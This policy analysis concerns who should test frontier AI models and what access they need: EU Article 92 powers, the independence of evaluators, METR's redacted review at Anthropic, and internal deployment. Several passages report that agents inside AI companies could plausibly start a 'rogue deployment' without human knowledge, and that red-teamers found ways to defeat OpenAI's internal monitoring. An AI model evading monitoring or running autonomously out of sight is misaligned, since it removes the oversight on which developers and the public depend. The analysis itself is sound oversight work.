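Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would start almost immediately. At 14 points a year, the top score on Epoch AI's index would rise by 21 points in that time, slightly more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. If Congress wrote a relative threshold into the statute as a fixed score, it would be out of date before it applied, which is a strong reason to let the regulator set that number. An absolute threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, could go into the statute now, and the regulator would only have to keep its test up to date.

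## Access and independence: who runs the tests and what they may see

A regulator that has set a threshold still needs someone to test models against it. The people who know a model best work for its developer, which usually has the most to gain from a favourable result. Outsiders have less reason to bias the result, but they can test only what the developer chooses or is legally required to show them.

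### What each level of access reveals

Anyone can question a released model through its website or its programming interface (API). This is enough to prove that the model can do a given task, and a patient tester could try tasks from hundreds of fields. But the developer's safeguards are running, so when the model fails, an outsider often can't tell whether it lacked the skill, it refused, or a filter blocked its answer.

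| Access | What a tester can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Successes in any field, under the conditions customers face | Whether a failure comes from a lack of skill or a safeguard |
| Interface with safeguards off and the model's reasoning visible | Skill apart from refusals, and some signs of cheating or evaluation awareness | Whether further training would bring out more skill |
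| Model weights (the trained parameters) | What the model can do after further training, and how it works internally | Whether the developer trained it on the test questions |
| Internal records and staff | Training data, compute, in-house test results and how the company uses the model | Whether the records are complete |

When a model refuses a test task, developers sometimes assume it could have done the task. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes how OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra can do. This makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous skill, but a model may also refuse a task it couldn't have done. An outside tester with access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse wouldn't need the assumption.

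Internal records are especially useful for judging how broad a model's abilities are. A developer has probably tested its model in far more subjects than an outsider has time for, and its records can show which results to distrust. In 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading (METR, 2025). But a tester who has the records and not the model must trust that the developer measured properly.

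### What the European Commission can demand

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission online text), the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it has already requested are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

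Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 specifies that the Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission may ask for everything the developer's employees can see, and more if the evaluation requires it.

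The developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed for the service. This sounds like a detail, but testers need about 3,000 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 0.1 percent. If each attempt takes an agent ten minutes and the developer allows only one at a time, a single task takes

3,000 × 10 minutes = 30,000 minutes ≈ 21 days

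With 100 attempts running at once, it takes five hours.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as needed to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions in the logs and train its next model on them. However, security staff also use logs to detect a thief or an agent that has left its test environment. Running a dangerous hacking test without logs would be reckless, so the Commission would have to keep its own.

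The Commission can demand only access that suits the aims of the evaluation, so it would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights to run a multiple-choice test. It can impose an interim ban before it opens formal proceedings, but a refusal of access might not be enough to justify a ban, because there must also be an urgent risk of serious damage.

The Commission's AI Office started by requesting information from developers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, says the "simple" requests were less simple than their title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their heavier duties. The office has also opened a channel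 for whistleblowers, who could alert evaluators to records they didn't know existed.

### Choosing independent experts

The European Commission can appoint outside experts to test a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through an EU procurement procedure, or directly from its scientific panel. To judge their independence, the Commission considers whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether it has appointed them before. It also looks at their contracts with the developer in question or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months.

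None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This prevents developers from delaying a test by challenging every name on the list.

The experts with the most relevant experience tend to have the most ties to AI companies. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to their models and free use of them. It also provides technical assistance to the AI Office. Excluding every expert with such ties would rule out many of the people who have studied the most advanced models with the companies' cooperation. It makes more sense to require experts to disclose their ties and to bar them from evaluating the models of any company that supplies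 much of their funding.

The EU Code of Practice asks developers of systemic-risk models to find qualified, independent outside evaluators to assess their models in addition to their own staff. It makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer that searches early and finds nobody suitable. The second exception is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers an incentive to be too selective.

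The AI Office therefore wants a common standard. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which the office presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Under the proposal, which may still change, evaluators should know the field they are testing and be free of managerial, financial or operational influence from the developer. The office should set a separate pass mark for independence, because in a combined score strong qualifications could make up for close ties to the developer.

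### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

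METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic's records. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. But Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

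The access proved useful when METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to the twofold threshold.

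METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on the team agreed with the main estimate. The benchmark evidence gave 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. At those two extremes, the progress that used to take Anthropic a year would now take

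12 / 1.1 ≈ 10.9 months

12 / 2.9 ≈ 4.1 months

A regulator could tolerate the first figure, but the second would make an annual review nearly useless. METR also guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Most of the evidence that could narrow these ranges is secret. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Otherwise, readers might have assumed that the published benchmarks were all the evidence.

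Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders can see that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but they can't properly check how METR decided that AI was the main reason.

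METR also depended on Anthropic in less visible ways. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

METR still criticised Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of staff. These criticisms are fairly good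 evidence that METR's judgement was independent, even though it relied on Anthropic for access.

### What a regulator could do that METR could not

The Commission can compel a developer to cooperate. Anthropic was free to decline METR's requests, but a developer that refuses the Commission access under Article 92 risks a fine. The Commission could also test the model itself rather than rely on the company's scores.

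It is less clear whether the Commission could have carried out the check that Anthropic dropped. Article 92 provides access to a model, but how a company divides its compute between safety and other research is a fact about the company. The Commission could ask for the figures in a request for information, but it would have to connect them to one of the developer's duties under the Act.

Secrecy would remain a problem, because the European Commission must protect business secrets and a public account of its findings might have as many gaps as METR's. But the Commission could act on evidence that it can't publish, whereas METR could only publish its conclusion and hope that somebody acted on it. If the Commission moved towards a fine, the developer could see the documents behind the preliminary findings and contest those findings, so at least one well-informed party would check the Commission's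 reasoning.

Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. That could get the evidence to legislators, though they would need experts to interpret it. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

METR's weak position may have made researchers more candid in interviews. They told it how their work had changed, for instance that they now tried many ideas they would once have skipped. They might be more guarded with an agency that could fine their employer. A regulator could reduce this problem by separating the people who conduct interviews from those who decide on penalties, but the Commission does both under the Act.

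### The state, hired experts or the developer

| | State testers | Hired experts | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Varies, and the state competes with companies for staff | High in a few organisations | Highest for its own models |
| Cost | Taxpayers pay for staff and computing | A client, a donor or the state pays | Low, because the staff and computers are already there |
| Secrecy | Can handle classified material, but may publish little | The contract decides what they may publish | Sees everything and publishes what it likes |
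| Independence | From the company, though not from politics | Depends on funding and future access | None |

Companies can refuse access to state testers who have no legal powers. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, the company's chief executive promised to give outside evaluators access. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but they were left to the company. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

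Hired experts can be both skilled and critical, as METR was, but good ones are expensive. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donations let an evaluator refuse the companies' money, but it still needs their permission. The state could supply both by appointing the experts itself, as Article 92 allows.

The developer can test most cheaply, and for a broad evaluation with hundreds of tasks it may be the only party that can afford to test everything. A regulator could let it do so and then have outsiders repeat a random sample. Suppose a developer reports 100 results and has misstated five of them. If outsiders repeat 20 of the 100 tests, their chance of missing all five is

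(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

so they catch at least one about 68 percent of the time. If they repeat 40 tests, the chance rises to about 93 percent. A sample of this kind works against false reports, but it won't reveal a test that the developer never ran, and the outsiders need the same model and settings. They should also choose some tests of their own.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR's work at Anthropic had expertise and access, but outsiders cannot repeat the part that relied on redacted evidence.

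### Trade secrets, security and evaluators inside the company

Companies object that outsiders could leak trade secrets or let someone steal a model. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its compute and training are commercially sensitive. A regulator should take the risk of misuse seriously, since a full account of how a model designs a pathogen would be dangerous. Commercial sensitivity is a good reason to keep details from competitors, but a weak reason to keep them from an official bound to secrecy.

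The security concern has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys to public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and called both incidents near misses. The theft of a leading model's weights would be far worse. The EU requires its experts to maintain security protocols, but a small organisation may struggle to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service.

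One way to give outside evaluators more access is to have them work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes reports that six people received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally.

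Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI companies, according to Martino Lena, and the draft SAFE AI Act would do something similar with US officials. Embedded evaluators don't need to take the model weights off site, which removes the strongest security objection. But they work on equipment that the company controls and may come to see its staff as colleagues. Rotating them between companies would help with the second problem, but companies would worry more about their secrets.

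Access can't settle every dispute. Martino Lena argues that many of the choices developers make, such as when to stop testing, look technical but involve values. Lena proposes that regulators list these choices and require developers to disclose each one. An embedded evaluator would then know which decisions to ask about.

### Models in use before release

Embedded evaluators can also examine unreleased models. A company may use a new model internally for months, to write code or run experiments, before it releases the model or decides not to. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was an inadequate way to manage risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released.

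In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on the pilot concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR did not report finding one.

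A company's monitoring is supposed to catch such agents. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. A test of the finished model at release would have missed these flaws, because they were in the company's defences.

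Internal models also affect estimates of how fast capabilities are growing. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was about 1.7 times before the most recent internal models and about 1.9 times with them. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that capability had jumped once without a lasting change of pace.

The delays can be long even when an outsider has good access. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's threshold on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models in question, and by then the company had newer models. If a company has already used a model internally for five months, officials who get the 30 days of early access in the US order of June 2026 will see it after most of the risk from internal use has passed.

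European law may not cover these models, because the AI Act excludes research, development and prototyping before a model goes on the market. A company that mainly uses a model to improve the next one could argue that this is research. The Commission could reply that, under recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the same recital repeats the exclusion. The Commission could also argue that using a model to write the code for a company's products goes beyond research.

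A law could instead require a test when a model becomes available to most of a company's employees, a date that METR used to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. A developer could postpone such a test by limiting the model to a few hundred researchers, who might be using it to build its successor. METR (2025) planned to assess each company as a whole periodically, whatever models it was using. A company couldn't then delay a review by delaying a release, but the reviews would have to be frequent. If Anthropic really is progressing at twice its old pace, it would make as much progress between six-monthly reviews as it used to make between annual ones.
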